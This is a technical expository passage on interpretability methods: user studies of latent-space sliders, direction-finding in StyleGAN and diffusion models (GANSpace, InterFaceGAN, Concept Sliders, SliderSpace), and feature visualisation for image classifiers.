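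In the static task, no difference between models passed the significance threshold on any measure. With exemplars on Sinelines, participants did better on the entangled autoencoder than on the formula itself, scoring 81% against 65%. The p-value for this difference was 0.003, which would look convincing if the study had run only one test. With traversals on dSprites, participants answered 56% of questions correctly for the autoencoder, 73% for the VAE and 60% for the ground truth.

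Asking participants whether they understood was no more informative. Those shown dSprites exemplars rated their agreement with "The dial makes sense" at 3.86 out of 5 for the autoencoder and 3.80 for the ground truth. Apparently, people can feel that a set of pictures makes sense even when the dimension behind it blends several factors.

### Why people did well on the wrong model

Ross and colleagues also watched a few people do the tasks while thinking aloud. One participant began the static task by forming hypotheses about what the dimensions meant, then found them "irrelevant" to answering the questions. Another described matching pictures directly, without trying to tell the dimensions apart, because the task only required finding the group that the test image most resembled.

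This strategy worked especially well on the Sinelines autoencoder because the examples within each group, "high" or "low", were often very similar. Participants could match a new curve to the right group without knowing what the curves had in common.

The ground-truth model, on the other hand, has dimensions that are simple to describe but hard to recognise in a still picture. The clearest case is phase, where a wave that starts at 0 is identical to one that starts at 2π. The "low" group for phase runs from about 0.06 to 0.31, and the "high" group runs from about 5.97 to 6.22, which is equivalent to −0.31 to −0.06, just below the low group. Rotation in dSprites has the same problem. Accuracy was close to 100% for shape, size and slope but fell to around a third for some other dimensions, especially these periodic ones. Someone who recognised the middle group and guessed between the two ends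 would still score two-thirds on average, so participants must have had trouble with the middle as well.

Other Sinelines dimensions can hide one another. When the frequency is low and the phase is near zero, sin(z_4·t) is roughly z_4·t, and the curve becomes approximately

x_t ≈ (z_1 + z_3·z_4)·t + z_2

A taller wave then looks just like a steeper line. Participants had trouble with these cases and with judging the frequency of a nearly flat wave.

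The layout of the page also affected accuracy. In a traversal of horizontal position, the shape moves from left to right within each picture while the pictures run from left to right across the page. Participants struggled with questions about horizontal position but answered those about vertical position almost perfectly. With exemplars, which have no such row, accuracy for both directions fell between these two levels. Ross and colleagues suggest showing spatial changes over time, as a slider does, instead of across the page.

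### Two displays or two tasks?

These results don't quite establish that sliders teach people more than traversals do, because the tasks differed in much more than the display. The slider task involved all the dimensions at once, gave constant feedback, and showed the controls and the goal in the same view. Ross and colleagues deliberately left these features out of the static task so that it would represent the way researchers had usually tested interpretability.

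A direct comparison would give one group traversals and another sliders for the same length of time, then give both the same test. Some of the failure is due to the questions, and without that comparison we can't tell how much is due to the format. Even someone who understood phase perfectly would find it hard to tell 0.1 from 6.2, and a slider might not help.

The study shows that a good score on a static quiz is weak evidence of understanding. Readers also have reason to distrust their own impressions of a published traversal, because the participants were about as satisfied with muddled dimensions as with clean ones.

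### Handwritten digits

For MNIST, where nobody knows the true factors, Ross and colleagues used only the slider task. They compared five kinds of model, including the autoencoder, the VAE, InfoGAN and the β-TCVAE, which is a VAE with an extra penalty for statistical dependence between its dimensions. A semi-supervised β-TCVAE received the digit labels during training, and its users could pick the digit with a set of unlabelled buttons.

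They also lowered the target, requiring the two digits to share 75% of the pixels that were white in either one. Participants could skip after 45 seconds. With five continuous dimensions or the nearest equivalent, the completion rates were 0.38 for the autoencoder, 0.40 for the VAE, 0.51 for InfoGAN, 0.62 for the β-TCVAE and 0.73 for the semi-supervised model. Each figure comes from 15 people who saw only that model.

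The gap in completion between the best and worst models had a p-value of 0.0006, which did not meet the strict threshold. The two models did differ clearly on a second measure, the image's distance from the target summed over the whole attempt. InfoGAN's published rows are easy to read, but its users solved only about half the targets and rated it about as hard as the autoencoder (5.7 and 5.6 out of 7). This comparison is rough because InfoGAN's targets came from its prior, while the other models' targets came from real digits.

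We can't infer much about learning without labels from the semi-supervised model's success, because its digit selector gives it an obvious advantage when the task is to reproduce a digit. In a separate study, ten students thought aloud while using three of the models, and all ten commented in some way on being able to choose the number.

Ross and colleagues excluded participants who solved none of their seven targets. That left 88% of recruits for the semi-supervised model with ten continuous dimensions, but only 42% for the ten-dimensional autoencoder. The published completion rates are 0.71 and 0.35 respectively. If we count everyone excluded as having solved nothing, the rates drop to about 0.62 and 0.15. The exclusions therefore make the autoencoder look better than it was, and the real gap between the models is probably larger than published.

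### The labels people chose

The ten students could type a label next to each control. Only two labelled any dimension of the autoencoder, while all ten labelled at least one dimension of each of the other two models. For one dimension of the five-dimensional semi-supervised model, the labels were "ccw" (counterclockwise), "LR Skew", "Rotation", "rotate" and "skew rotate cw/ccw". The students chose these labels independently, so their agreement is good evidence that the dimension had a meaning they could all find.

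Even for this model, the students agreed on only some dimensions. Their labels for another dimension were "up", "Widthish", "paint white" and "rotate cw, change focus", which have little in common. In the β-TCVAE, many labels described one digit turning into another, such as "6-7" or "3-5-6". Such a dimension may be smooth and easy to follow on some digits but meaningless on the rest. The researchers judged the labels' consistency themselves, and with five students per model size they had few labels to compare.

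Students also rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, whether they understood what many of the dimensions meant. With five continuous dimensions, the average was 3.6 for the semi-supervised model and 1.4 for the autoencoder. With ten, the semi-supervised model's average fell to 2.4.

Yet the online participants completed almost as many targets with ten dimensions as with five (0.71 and 0.73). The training penalty had switched off several of the ten dimensions, which students labelled "nothing" or "ignore". This may explain the similar results, because an extra slider that does nothing is confusing but doesn't change the image.

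### Understanding or easier searching

Someone could reproduce a target without understanding what the sliders do, by moving each one to wherever the agreement percentage is highest. Several participants did this with the autoencoder. One said the method was so easy that they could hold a conversation while doing it. Perhaps the ground-truth models were just easier to search this way.

Ross and colleagues consider one version of this objection, that a model that can produce only a few kinds of image gives its users less to search through. They use reconstruction error as a rough guide, since a model that reproduces its inputs poorly probably has a narrower range. On MNIST, the β-TCVAE had the highest error, at 25.4 compared with 15.5 for the autoencoder, so a narrower range would favour it. But users did better with the semi-supervised model, which had a lower error of 20.8. On the Sinelines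 dataset, the formula has no reconstruction error and still had the highest completion rate.

These comparisons deal with the size of the search, but the arrangement of the sliders matters too. Take the earlier example in which width changes the picture by 3 per unit and tilt by 1. If w and t are the distances still to go on each slider, the squared error is

9w² + t²

A person who knows nothing about width or tilt can set each slider to its best position in turn and finish in one pass. Now turn the sliders by 45 degrees so that each one mixes width and tilt. With a and b as the distances still to go, the same error becomes

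5a² + 5b² − 8ab

The best position for a is now 0.8b, and the best position for b is then 0.8 times that, or 0.64 of where b started. Each pass through the sliders leaves 64% of the distance, so five passes remove nearly 90% of it. An entangled model would therefore have a lower completion rate under a time limit even if nobody understood either model. Reconstruction error can't rule this out, because rotating the slider directions doesn't change which images the model can produce.

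People's behaviour is better evidence of understanding. When participants found a model clear, they said they knew which slider to move, and in which direction, before touching it. Their performance improved most consistently from earlier to later questions on the ground-truth and semi-supervised models, and sometimes got worse on the autoencoders. A convenient arrangement of sliders would help as much on the first question as on the last, so the improvement suggests that people were learning something about the dimensions. It's hard to say how much of the gap in completion rates comes from this learning and how much from easier searching.

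Ross and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. Eight of the ten students complained that the agreement percentage didn't match how similar the digits looked to them. Designers would need to choose a new similarity measure for each kind of data, and the method can't test a model that has no generator. Ross and colleagues also expected that moving tens or hundreds of sliders at once would overwhelm people.

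### Later studies of latent sliders

The number of sliders mattered much sooner than that. In *GANSlider*, Dang, Mecke and Buschek (2022) had 138 people reproduce faces from StyleGAN2 with one to ten sliders. They left out the agreement percentage because some earlier participants had relied on it and ignored the sliders.

Each additional slider increased the number of actions by an estimated 19%. It also multiplied the odds of a higher rating for "I could interpret which feature individual sliders represented" by 0.66, so going from one slider to five cuts those odds to about a fifth of their original value. Dang and colleagues recommend at most three to five sliders for ordinary users. They assigned the sliders to principal components in order of variance, so the tasks with more sliders also included weaker directions. These may have been harder to name, which may explain some of the decline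 in ratings.

They also tested sliders combined with traversals. Half the tasks used sliders with a strip of five preview images, showing what the current face would become at each position. With plain sliders, people's first moves tended to take them away from the target, because they were trying each control to see what it did. With the previews, this pattern disappeared and people needed about 17% fewer actions. However, Dang and colleagues found no evidence that people finished sooner or more accurately, possibly because looking at the strips takes time and attention.

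A small pilot from 2026 found something similar. Li and colleagues had 15 students reproduce images of wild animals with GANSlider's preview strips and with LatentGandr, which shows a map of image neighbourhoods, then grids of variations within the chosen one. Accuracy was similar, but LatentGandr took more actions and more time. The students found LatentGandr easier to start using but preferred sliders for fine adjustments, and in both tools they found it somewhat unclear which features each control changed. Li and colleagues conclude that LatentGandr gives users better control and understanding, but the accuracy and timing results don't support this.

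Mallavarapu and Gu (2026), in *DimSteer*, applied the idea to writing. Their tool finds directions along which a language model's drafts vary for a given prompt, has another model label them, and offers them as sliders. Sixteen participants reported less mental demand, effort and frustration with the tool than with prompting alone, and about the same success. Fifteen disagreed that they would have thought to ask for the same changes in a prompt. That is a good reason to offer people sliders for dimensions they haven't named, but it doesn't show whether participants understood those dimensions. Mallavarapu and Gu gave every slider a label and sample text from both ends and compared the tool with prompting, so the study can't show how much people would have learned from the sliders alone.

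## Sliders for photographic image generators

Nobody has a list of the true factors behind a photograph. A photographic image generator may have hundreds of latent numbers, and none of them has to match a property people can name. Researchers who want sliders usually look for directions that change many of these numbers together. Much of this work has used StyleGAN, a family of GANs that makes realistic pictures of faces, cats and cars.

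StyleGAN draws 512 numbers, z, from a standard Gaussian. A small network M turns them into another 512 numbers, w = M(z), and every later layer uses w to adjust the picture it is building. The axes of z have no special status, because z spreads equally in all directions and turning its axes mixes the changes without affecting the statistics, as Zhu, Xu and Tao (2021), in *Where and What?*, illustrate with the colours of a wall and a floor. The distribution of w does have a shape, because M learned it during training. Once someone has chosen a direction v, the traversal is

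w' = w + t·v

where t is the position of the slider. The same formula works in z.

### Directions from principal components

Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues (2020), in *GANSpace*, choose v without labels. They draw a million random z, convert each to w, and run principal component analysis on the results, which takes about two minutes on a good desktop computer. They turn each component into a slider and order the sliders by how much w varies along each component.

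GANSpace tested the ordering of its principal components on images of cats. When the first eight coordinates were fixed and the other 504 randomised, the cat's pose and the camera angle stayed roughly the same while the animal and the background changed. Randomising only the first eight had the opposite effect. When eight random directions were used instead, fixing those directions left almost everything free to change, and randomising them changed almost nothing. The first few components therefore control most of the large changes in layout, which helps someone who can only try a few sliders.

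Some components still mix properties. In the face model, the second component turns the head and also changes the person's apparent gender. Härkönen and colleagues found that adding the step to w in only the first three layers gives a purer rotation. They built a program with sliders in which a user picks a component and a range of layers, looks at the result and names it. The components are computed automatically, but a person selected the clean controls in the published figures. The face model has 18 layers, so there are 171 ranges of consecutive layers for each of 512 components, or about 87,500 possible sliders.

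Components that are nearly statistically independent can still mix visual attributes. Härkönen and colleagues measured at most 0.3 bits of mutual information between pairs of components, compared with 6.9 to 8.7 bits of entropy in each component, yet one component combines head rotation with gender. The paper's NeurIPS (2020) meta-review mentions reviewers' concerns that principal components are not necessarily the right directions, but describes the components as reasonable in practice. Palaev, Lukmanov and Khan (2023), in *Exploring Semantic Variations in GAN Latent Spaces via Matrix Factorization*, agree that GANSpace's edits can be highly entangled. They report cleaner edits from independent component analysis, which looks for directions that are as independent as possible instead of merely uncorrelated.

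Some of the mixtures reflect patterns in the training photographs. Making a car "sportier" puts it on an open road, while a "family" car appears in woods or on city streets, probably because advertisers photograph such cars that way. Turning a dog's head often opens its mouth. At the male end of one gender slider, the person seems to be standing in front of a microphone.

### Directions from a classifier's boundary

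In *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing* (2019), Shen, Gu and colleagues present InterFaceGAN, a method that starts from a property they want to control. They generated 500,000 faces with PGGAN, an older generator that has z but no w, and used a classifier to score each face for age, gender, smile, pose and eyeglasses. For each property, they took the 10,000 highest-scoring and 10,000 lowest-scoring faces and used a support vector machine to fit a flat boundary between the two groups of latent lists. The slider moves z to z + t·n, where n is the boundary's normal, the direction perpendicular to it. Any model that scores faces could replace the classifier, including one whose workings nobody understands.

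The boundaries correctly sorted at least 95% of the high- and low-scoring faces that Shen and colleagues held out from fitting. On the rest of the random faces, accuracy ranged from 90% for pose to 75% for age. A flat boundary describes ordinary faces less well than clear cases, although the classifier's mistakes on ambiguous faces may account for some of the drop.

Making a face look older can also add unwanted glasses because the normals for age and glasses point partly in the same direction. Suppose each property's score is proportional to n·z, where n is that property's normal, with length 1. Because the entries of z are independent with variance 1, the correlation between two scores is then n_1·n_2, the cosine of the angle between their normals. For age and glasses, the cosine was 0.38 and the correlation measured across the generated faces was 0.35, so the linear description fits quite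 well. Moving a face 3 units towards "old" also moves it 3 × 0.38 = 1.14 units towards "glasses". Shen and colleagues trace the overlap to the celebrity photographs used in training, in which older men are more likely to wear glasses.

They correct the direction by subtracting the overlap:

v = n_age − 0.38·n_glasses

The dot product of v and n_glasses is 0.38 − 0.38 = 0, so moving along v should not change the glasses score. In the PGGAN examples, the same subtraction makes it possible to add glasses to a face without changing its age or gender.

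In StyleGAN's w space, subtracting the glasses component from the age direction no longer worked, and the age direction still added glasses. The two directions were already nearly perpendicular, so there was almost nothing to subtract. Under the linear formula, the age direction couldn't add glasses in this case, so the formula must be wrong for at least part of the move. Perpendicular directions in latent space can therefore still have overlapping effects in the picture.

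### Long steps and different starting faces

For a random face, n·z follows a standard Gaussian, so fewer than one face in a million lies more than 5 units from the boundary. Shen and colleagues found that edits worked well near the boundary, but that beyond about 5 units the result no longer looked like the same person. They argue that this doesn't count against the directions, because the generator would almost never receive such inputs in normal use. That is fair, but when the end pictures of a traversal lie that far out, they show off-distribution behaviour, and they are also the pictures in which the change is easiest to see.

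*High Resolution Face Editing with Masked GAN Latent Code Optimization* (2021) reports that, in tests of InterFaceGAN on StyleGAN2, small steps barely changed the property being edited and large ones usually changed the person's identity. It uses a step of 1 as the best compromise.

Sliders differ in how far they can move before the images become unrealistic. GANSpace measures slider positions in standard deviations. The first ten or so components work well only between −2 and 2. A later component that controls the roundness of the face can work from −20 to 20, presumably because the latent vector w varies so little along it that each standard deviation is a short step.

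A slider's effect also depends on the starting image. The head-rotation slider turned every head that Härkönen and colleagues tried, but their wrinkle slider ages adults and has no significant effect on a child. Someone who tried it only on children would conclude that it was broken, just as the hand-written curve generator's frequency control seems to do nothing to a flat line. The makeup slider does little or nothing to male faces. Combining "masculine" with "adult" works at every setting except the one that should produce a masculine child. In BigGAN, a generator that covers many classes of object, a slider that makes the picture bluer might mean winter for one class and night for another.

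### Local directions and curved paths

GANSpace and InterFaceGAN use global directions, which are the same for every image. If a direction has different effects in different parts of the latent space, perhaps a slider should instead use a local direction, which is derived from the generator's behaviour around a particular starting image.

Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing the Latent Space of GAN through Local Dimension Estimation*, say that global directions have succeeded only in a limited area, and that for some starting points the image quality drops sharply. They find local directions by asking which small changes to z move w the most, and then measure how much the answer varies from place to place:

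Distortion = (average difference between two random points) / (average difference between two neighbouring points)

The "difference" is the angle between the sets of local directions at the two points. If the ratio were 1, the directions would vary no more across the whole space than between neighbours, and one global set might suit every image. With a high ratio, any global set will fit poorly somewhere. Choi and colleagues report that the ratio correlates strongly with how well global directions work, and that w has a lower ratio than the other layers of M. In a companion paper, *Finding the Global Semantic Representation in GAN through Fréchet Mean* (2022), they average the local directions from many points into a global set and report cleaner, more reliable edits than earlier global methods gave.

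A path can also bend, with a new direction chosen after each step. In *Rayleigh EigenDirections (REDs)*, Balakrishnan, Gadde and colleagues (2022) wanted to change a face's hair while keeping its identity, which they measured with a face-recognition network that outputs 512 numbers. At each point, they looked for the small step that changed the hair most while leaving these numbers almost unchanged. If the set of faces with one identity is curved, a straight path that starts along it drifts away, and the error grows with the square of the distance, so going twice as far would change the identity about four times as much.

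Balakrishnan and colleagues generated five paths of five steps from each of 50 random faces. Recalculating the direction at every step preserved identity better than continuing in a straight line, and the hair changed just as much. However, finding the directions at one point takes 1,025 runs of the generator. In a similar experiment on living rooms, the piece of furniture that was supposed to stay fixed often moved slightly at each step, and the pictures showed more damage further along the path. For simple properties with a single score, Balakrishnan and colleagues say their method performs about as well as global straight directions, with some failures.

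Song, Keller and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Traversals in Generative Models as Potential Flows*, train a small network for each slider that gives the next step from the current position and time. They report better disentanglement scores than with straight paths. In their hair-colour examples, a straight-path method also changes hair length, an earlier curved-path method changes the haircut, and theirs changes only the colour. The earlier method's paths are so nearly straight that Song and colleagues had to magnify the bend 200 times to make it visible. Its results therefore provide little evidence about the value of curvature.

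Local and curved methods make better edits in these experiments, but they are harder to learn from. A viewer can work out what a global slider does by trying it on a few faces, then try to predict its effect on the next. If the program picks a new direction for each face, the viewer learns what can vary around that face and may have to start again on another.

### Starting from a real photograph

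All these traversals start from latent numbers, which a real photograph doesn't have. Inversion finds some. One way is to search for the input whose output is closest to the photograph x:

z* = arg min ‖G(z) − x‖²

Another is to train an encoder. Either way, G(z*) becomes the baseline case, and the slider is applied to it.

Shen and colleagues found that both approaches gave poor reconstructions with PGGAN. Given a photograph of an East Asian person, the model tended to produce a Western face. StyleGAN did much better when they let each layer have its own w. This gives the search 18 × 512 = 9,216 numbers to adjust instead of 512, so it can reproduce details that no single w could.

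Letting each layer have its own vector should make editing less reliable. Normally every layer receives the same w, and researchers find their directions using samples made that way. A photograph that needs 18 very different vectors may lie far from those samples, and the age direction may not change age there. Searching for a single w keeps the face close to the samples, but the result may be a lookalike rather than the person photographed. Shen and colleagues' examples partly fit this account. Even PGGAN faces that didn't resemble their photographs could be edited, but the StyleGAN edits also looked successful, and they didn't measure how much the closer match reduced editability.

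The trade-off matters more for retouching a portrait, which must still show the right person, than for studying what a slider does, where a lookalike can be just as informative. In *InterFaceGAN*, Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020) also describe a way to edit photographs without inverting them. They use the slider to make pairs of artificial faces, before and after the change, and train a second network to turn one into the other. That network then works directly on photographs.

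### Concept Sliders for diffusion models

Diffusion models have largely replaced GANs for making pictures from text. A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes it in steps. At each step, a network ε takes the noisy image and the prompt and predicts the noise to subtract. The starting noise contains far more numbers than StyleGAN's list of 512, and it doesn't offer the same ready-made controls. Changing the prompt is an imprecise substitute, since adding "old" can rearrange the whole picture.

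Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Sliders*, put the slider in the network's weights. They leave each original weight matrix W_0 alone and add a small learned change:

W = W_0 + α·BA

B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide, so their product is the same size as W_0, but B and A together have far fewer numbers to learn. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix and an inner width of 4, they have 8,000 numbers instead of a million. This technique is called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). The user sets α with the slider.

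To make an age slider, they train the altered network to predict

ε(x, "person") + η·[ε(x, "old person") − ε(x, "young person")]

where ε is the original network and η sets the strength. The bracket is the difference that the words make to the prediction. It may contain other differences too, for example if the model's old people are more often of one race. Gandikota and colleagues therefore repeat the comparison with the same race named in both prompts and add up the results, so that race largely cancels out.

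For changes that are hard to put into words, "Concept Sliders" trains an adapter on pairs of pictures. The adapter learns to remove noise from the "before" pictures when applied with a negative sign and from the "after" pictures when applied with a positive sign. The paper also uses this method to copy StyleGAN directions into a diffusion model. During generation, the adapter stays off for the first steps so that the original model sets the layout.

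They tested 30 concepts described in text and compared four of them in detail with Prompt-to-Prompt, an editing method that changes the prompt while reusing parts of the original computation. In the table, "match" is the increase in CLIP score, a neural network's measure of how well a picture fits a text. "Change" is LPIPS, a measure of how different the edited picture looks from the original.

| Concept | Match, Prompt-to-Prompt | Match, slider | Change, Prompt-to-Prompt | Change, slider |
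|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 1.10 | 3.93 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Hair | 3.45 | 5.59 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Sky | 0.43 | 1.56 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Rusty | 7.67 | 7.60 | 0.25 | 0.09 |

The sliders matched the text better in three cases and about equally well in the fourth, and changed the picture less in all four. But these figures come from a single positive setting, so they don't show whether the effect grows evenly or whether the negative side works. The evidence is better for an eye-size slider trained on picture pairs. Gandikota and colleagues measured the eyes with a program that labels the parts of a face, and found that their average area grew smoothly to 2.75 times the original.

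In a study with human raters, sliders for "realistic image" and "fixed hands" made the pictures look significantly more realistic. The raters judged the pictures and didn't have to work out what a slider did.

Later work builds sliders by other methods. *FreeSliders* (2025) offers sliders for images, audio and video without training an adapter. *LoRA Direction Extraction for Controllable Light Toggling in FLUX.1 Kontext* (2026) trains an adapter whose sign switches the lights in a scene on or off.

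### SliderSpace and directions without chosen names

Gandikota, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SliderSpace*, wanted sliders that nobody had thought to ask for. The user supplies only a prompt, such as "picture of a monster". The program generates about 5,000 pictures from it, converts each to a list of numbers with CLIP, and finds the principal components of these lists. It then trains one adapter per component, rewarding it for moving the pictures in that component's direction:

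loss = 1 − cos(change in the CLIP numbers, v_i)

The loss is zero when the change points exactly along v_i. Finding 64 sliders takes under two hours on one graphics processor. A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then names each slider by describing the change between pairs of pictures from it.

In the user study, SliderSpace made pictures with three of its 32 sliders switched on at random, and people compared grids of these pictures with grids from other methods. Against the same model without sliders, people chose the SliderSpace grid as more diverse 72.4% of the time, more useful 66.0% and more creative 68.1%. When a language model had varied the prompts for the other grid, all three figures were 62.5%. The base model is a version of Stable Diffusion XL retrained to make a picture in four steps, and such sped-up versions tend to lose variety. Against the original, slower Stable Diffusion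 XL, the figures were 65.3%, 61.2% and 59.2%.

In a second test, SliderSpace produced 64 sliders for artistic style. Gandikota and colleagues compared the resulting pictures with a collection made by naming 4,388 artists whose styles the model can imitate. The SliderSpace pictures matched the collection's spread of styles more closely than pictures made with 64 Concept Sliders did. People also preferred the SliderSpace pictures to those made with the artists' names, and found the two equally diverse.

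None of the people who gave these ratings moved a slider. The ratings show that the sliders add variety people like, which they could do even if each one blended several properties and had a misleading name.

### Matching a word and revealing a dimension

A Concept Slider for age is an adapter trained to make an image generator's pictures match the word "old". If the slider works, the model can make a person look older and has learned what the word means in pictures. The original network may still have had no dimension for age, because the adapter was added to it.

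InterFaceGAN does not change the generator, but it also starts from a chosen property. It finds a direction for that property by fitting a support vector machine to labelled examples. A support vector machine will return a boundary for any set of labels, even random ones, so finding a direction does not show that the generator had already learned it. Evidence for that comes from using the direction to sort new faces, which it does correctly. GANSpace finds directions first and names them afterwards. SliderSpace also names its directions afterwards, but they depend on what CLIP measures, and it trains new adapters to follow them.

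A slider that works well for editing can be less useful for studying the generator. If a slider makes a car sportier and also changes the road, the new road is a flaw in the edit, but it shows that the generator associates sporty cars with open roads. Härkönen and colleagues recommend their method for finding such biases. Subtracting one direction from another, or naming the same race in both prompts, removes these associations from the slider. This makes the edit cleaner, but it also hides from the viewer an association that the model still has.

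Researchers can also test a latent direction on unedited images. Every face StyleGAN makes has a position along the age direction, so they can check whether faces further along it look older. An adapter such as a Concept Slider doesn't allow this test, because α is zero for every picture from the ordinary diffusion model.

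## Maximising and minimising the units of an image classifier

An image classifier doesn't generate pictures, so instead of moving a slider, the researcher changes the input picture and measures the unit's activation. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert did this for every channel of GoogLeNet, which sorts photographs into ImageNet's thousand categories. Most later methods change only one part of their procedure.

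### Choosing a number and climbing

The researcher first chooses what to maximise, which can be a single neuron, a channel or a whole layer. Olah and colleagues used channels for most of their images. DeepDream uses a whole layer and searches for images that make the sum of the layer's squared activations large.

Anyone who wants a picture of a category, such as "bell pepper", has one more decision to make. The classifier computes a score l_k for each category, called a logit, and then converts the scores into probabilities:

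p_k = exp(l_k) / Σ_j exp(l_j)

A picture can make a category more probable without raising its logit, by lowering the other logits. If all thousand logits start at 0, a picture that pushes the other 999 down to −10 raises the probability of "bell pepper" from 0.1% to about 96%, though it may contain nothing like a pepper. Olah and colleagues got better pictures by maximising logits. They mention this effect as the standard explanation, but suspect that probabilities may simply be harder to optimise. But Nguyen and colleagues point out that a picture that maximises the logit for "hartebeest", a kind of antelope, will probably also raise the logit for "impala", possibly even higher, so it needn't show what is distinctive about a hartebeest.

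The program starts from random noise x_0 and computes the gradient, which gives the effect of a small change in each pixel on the activation a. It takes a small step in that direction and repeats:

x_{t+1} = x_t + ε · ∂a(x_t)/∂x_t

Training a network uses the same kind of calculation to adjust the weights. Here the weights stay fixed and the pixels change.

### Why the plain method produces noise

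If the program does only this, it usually produces a picture of fine speckle that shows nothing recognisable but activates the unit very strongly. Nguyen and colleagues show one such picture that a classifier labels "bell pepper".

A simplified unit shows how speckle can be so effective. Suppose the unit takes the 154,587 numbers in a colour photograph, multiplies each by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, and adds the results. The signs of the weights follow no visible pattern. In an ordinary photograph, where the numbers differ from mid-grey by about 0.25, most of the contributions cancel out and the total is typically about 1 above or below zero. Shifting every number by 0.01 in the direction of its weight raises the total by 154,587 × 0.01 × 0.01, or about 15. The change is almost invisible, but the unit responds far more strongly to it than to the photograph itself. Real units are more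 complicated, but gradient steps exploit the same accumulation of tiny changes.

The layout of the network adds a regular pattern to the noise. Many layers take in small groups of neighbouring values, moving more than one position at a time. If a layer takes in pixels 1 to 3, then 3 to 5, then 5 to 7, pixels 3 and 5 are each in two groups, while pixel 4 is in only one. Gradient steps therefore change the odd pixels more than the even ones, which makes a checkerboard in two dimensions. Olah and colleagues think this is an important part of the cause, but say they don't fully understand why the patterns form.

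### The settings and what each one prevents

Tuning the step size carefully doesn't remove the noise. Olah and colleagues ran 2,560 steps at a learning rate of 0.05 with Adam, an update rule that adapts the step for each number separately. Most of the improvement came from two other changes.

The first was to stop adjusting pixels directly. Any image is a sum of striped waves, from broad gradients to stripes one pixel wide, and a Fourier transform converts between the two descriptions. The program adjusts a list of wave coefficients z and builds the image from them:

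x = F⁻¹(w · z)

F⁻¹ adds up the waves, and w gives the broad ones more weight, as in real photographs. Adam changes every entry of z by roughly similar amounts, so a wave with a tenth of the weight grows about a tenth as fast. Fine stripes can still form if the gradient consistently favours them, but broad shapes form sooner. Olah and colleagues counteracted unnatural colours in a similar way. Red, green and blue values tend to rise and fall together in photographs, so the team measured these correlations in the training set and adjusted combinations of colours that vary independently.

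The second change was to move the picture about at random before each step. The program pads it by 16 pixels to prevent artefacts at the edges, shifts it by up to 16 pixels, rescales it by up to 5%, rotates it by up to 5 degrees, shifts it again by up to 8 pixels, and crops off the padding. A pattern of one-pixel stripes might activate a unit only when it lines up exactly with the network's grid. A shift of one pixel puts the light stripes where the dark ones were, so the next step tends to undo the last. An ear 50 pixels wide is still recognisable after the same shift.

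A sequence in *SALVE* shows a successful maximisation, in which circular shapes emerge from the noise and then come to look like golf balls.

Olah and colleagues couldn't tell whether working with waves changes the final picture or only reaches it sooner. Ordinary gradient steps kept improving the pictures as the number of steps grew exponentially, so they might eventually produce the same result. But with every other aid switched off, working with waves still seemed to reduce the noise.

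### From free search to real photographs

All these aids are forms of regularisation, which means restricting the search to pictures that look reasonable. Olah and colleagues order the known methods by how strongly they restrict the search. With no restriction, the unit alone determines the picture, and the result is speckle unlike anything the network would be given in use. With the strongest restriction, the researcher searches only real photographs, which can mislead because they also contain things that often appear alongside what the unit detects, such as the branch under the bird described earlier.

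One family of methods in between penalises fine detail:

x* = arg max [a(x) − λR(x)]

R can be the total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, and λ sets its weight. Blurring the picture a little at every step has a similar effect. But an edge is also a large difference between neighbouring pixels, so both methods suppress real edges along with the noise. Another family of methods uses random shifts and rotations.

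Both kinds of method affect small-scale texture but do little for the picture's composition. Nguyen and colleagues describe pictures for "bell pepper" in which several shiny green fragments are scattered around instead of forming one pepper. These pictures are compatible with two explanations. The classifier may have learned only the look of the skin, which is enough to tell peppers from other things. Or it may have learned the whole pepper, and the search added fragments because this was the easiest way to raise the score by changing pixels.

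A learned image prior produces whole objects. Nguyen and colleagues fix a trained generator G and search its latent numbers h instead of the pixels:

h* = arg max [a(G(h)) − R(h)]

Every candidate is now an image the generator can produce, so the result has natural colours and a coherent layout. But the generator learned from photographs in which peppers are usually whole, so it would tend to draw a whole pepper even for a unit that responds only to shiny green skin. The prior makes the picture easier to read by filling in details the unit doesn't determine, and the viewer can't tell which details those are. The pictures also resembled the nine photographs that activated the unit most, so they added less variety than one might hope.

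### The minimising picture and the missing middle

Reversing the sign of each step produces the minimising picture. For a unit that only adds up weighted pixels, this would be the photographic negative of the maximising picture and add no information. Units deep in a classifier are not linear, so the two pictures can show different things. If the maximising picture is full of fur, we can't tell from it whether the unit separates fur from feathers or from smooth metal. A minimising picture full of smooth metal would suggest smooth metal, because it shows what lowers the unit's activation.

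GoogLeNet's units output zero whenever their weighted sum is negative, so optimisation has no slope to follow once the output reaches zero. To make a useful minimising picture, one therefore has to minimise the weighted sum instead of the output.

Even a good pair of maximising and minimising pictures leaves out most of a unit's behaviour. Two units might both respond to the share of a picture covered by fur, with the activation of one rising steadily with the share and the activation of the other staying near zero until fur covers 90% of the picture, then jumping. Both have the same maximising picture, all fur, and the same minimising picture, no fur. But they respond very differently to a photograph of a dog on a lawn, and most photographs also fall between the two extremes. Ordering real photographs by activation would reveal the difference.

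### Several pictures of one unit

A maximising picture can also mislead by showing only one of the things that a unit responds to. Starting again from different noise seldom helps, because the search tends to arrive at similar pictures, as Nguyen and colleagues note. Olah and colleagues instead make several pictures at once and add a diversity term that rewards differences between them. For each picture they compute a table G, whose entry for channels i and j is

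G_ij = Σ_{x,y} a_i(x, y) · a_j(x, y)

The sum runs over every position in the picture, so G records which channels are active together and ignores where. Pictures with similar textures have similar tables. The diversity term compares the tables of every pair of pictures a and b:

C = −Σ_a Σ_{b≠a} cos(G_a, G_b)

C is highest when the tables differ most, and the program maximises it together with the activation.

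Unit 143 in the layer mixed4a shows why the diversity term is useful. Its single maximising picture has eyes and downward curves, and looks like the tops of dogs' heads. With the diversity term, some of the pictures have no eyes and one has upward curves, which suggests that the unit responds mainly to the texture of fur. Olah and colleagues checked this against photographs that activate the unit, and it broadly held up. The photographs include a spoon whose colour and texture resemble dog fur. The single picture had therefore supported too narrow a reading.

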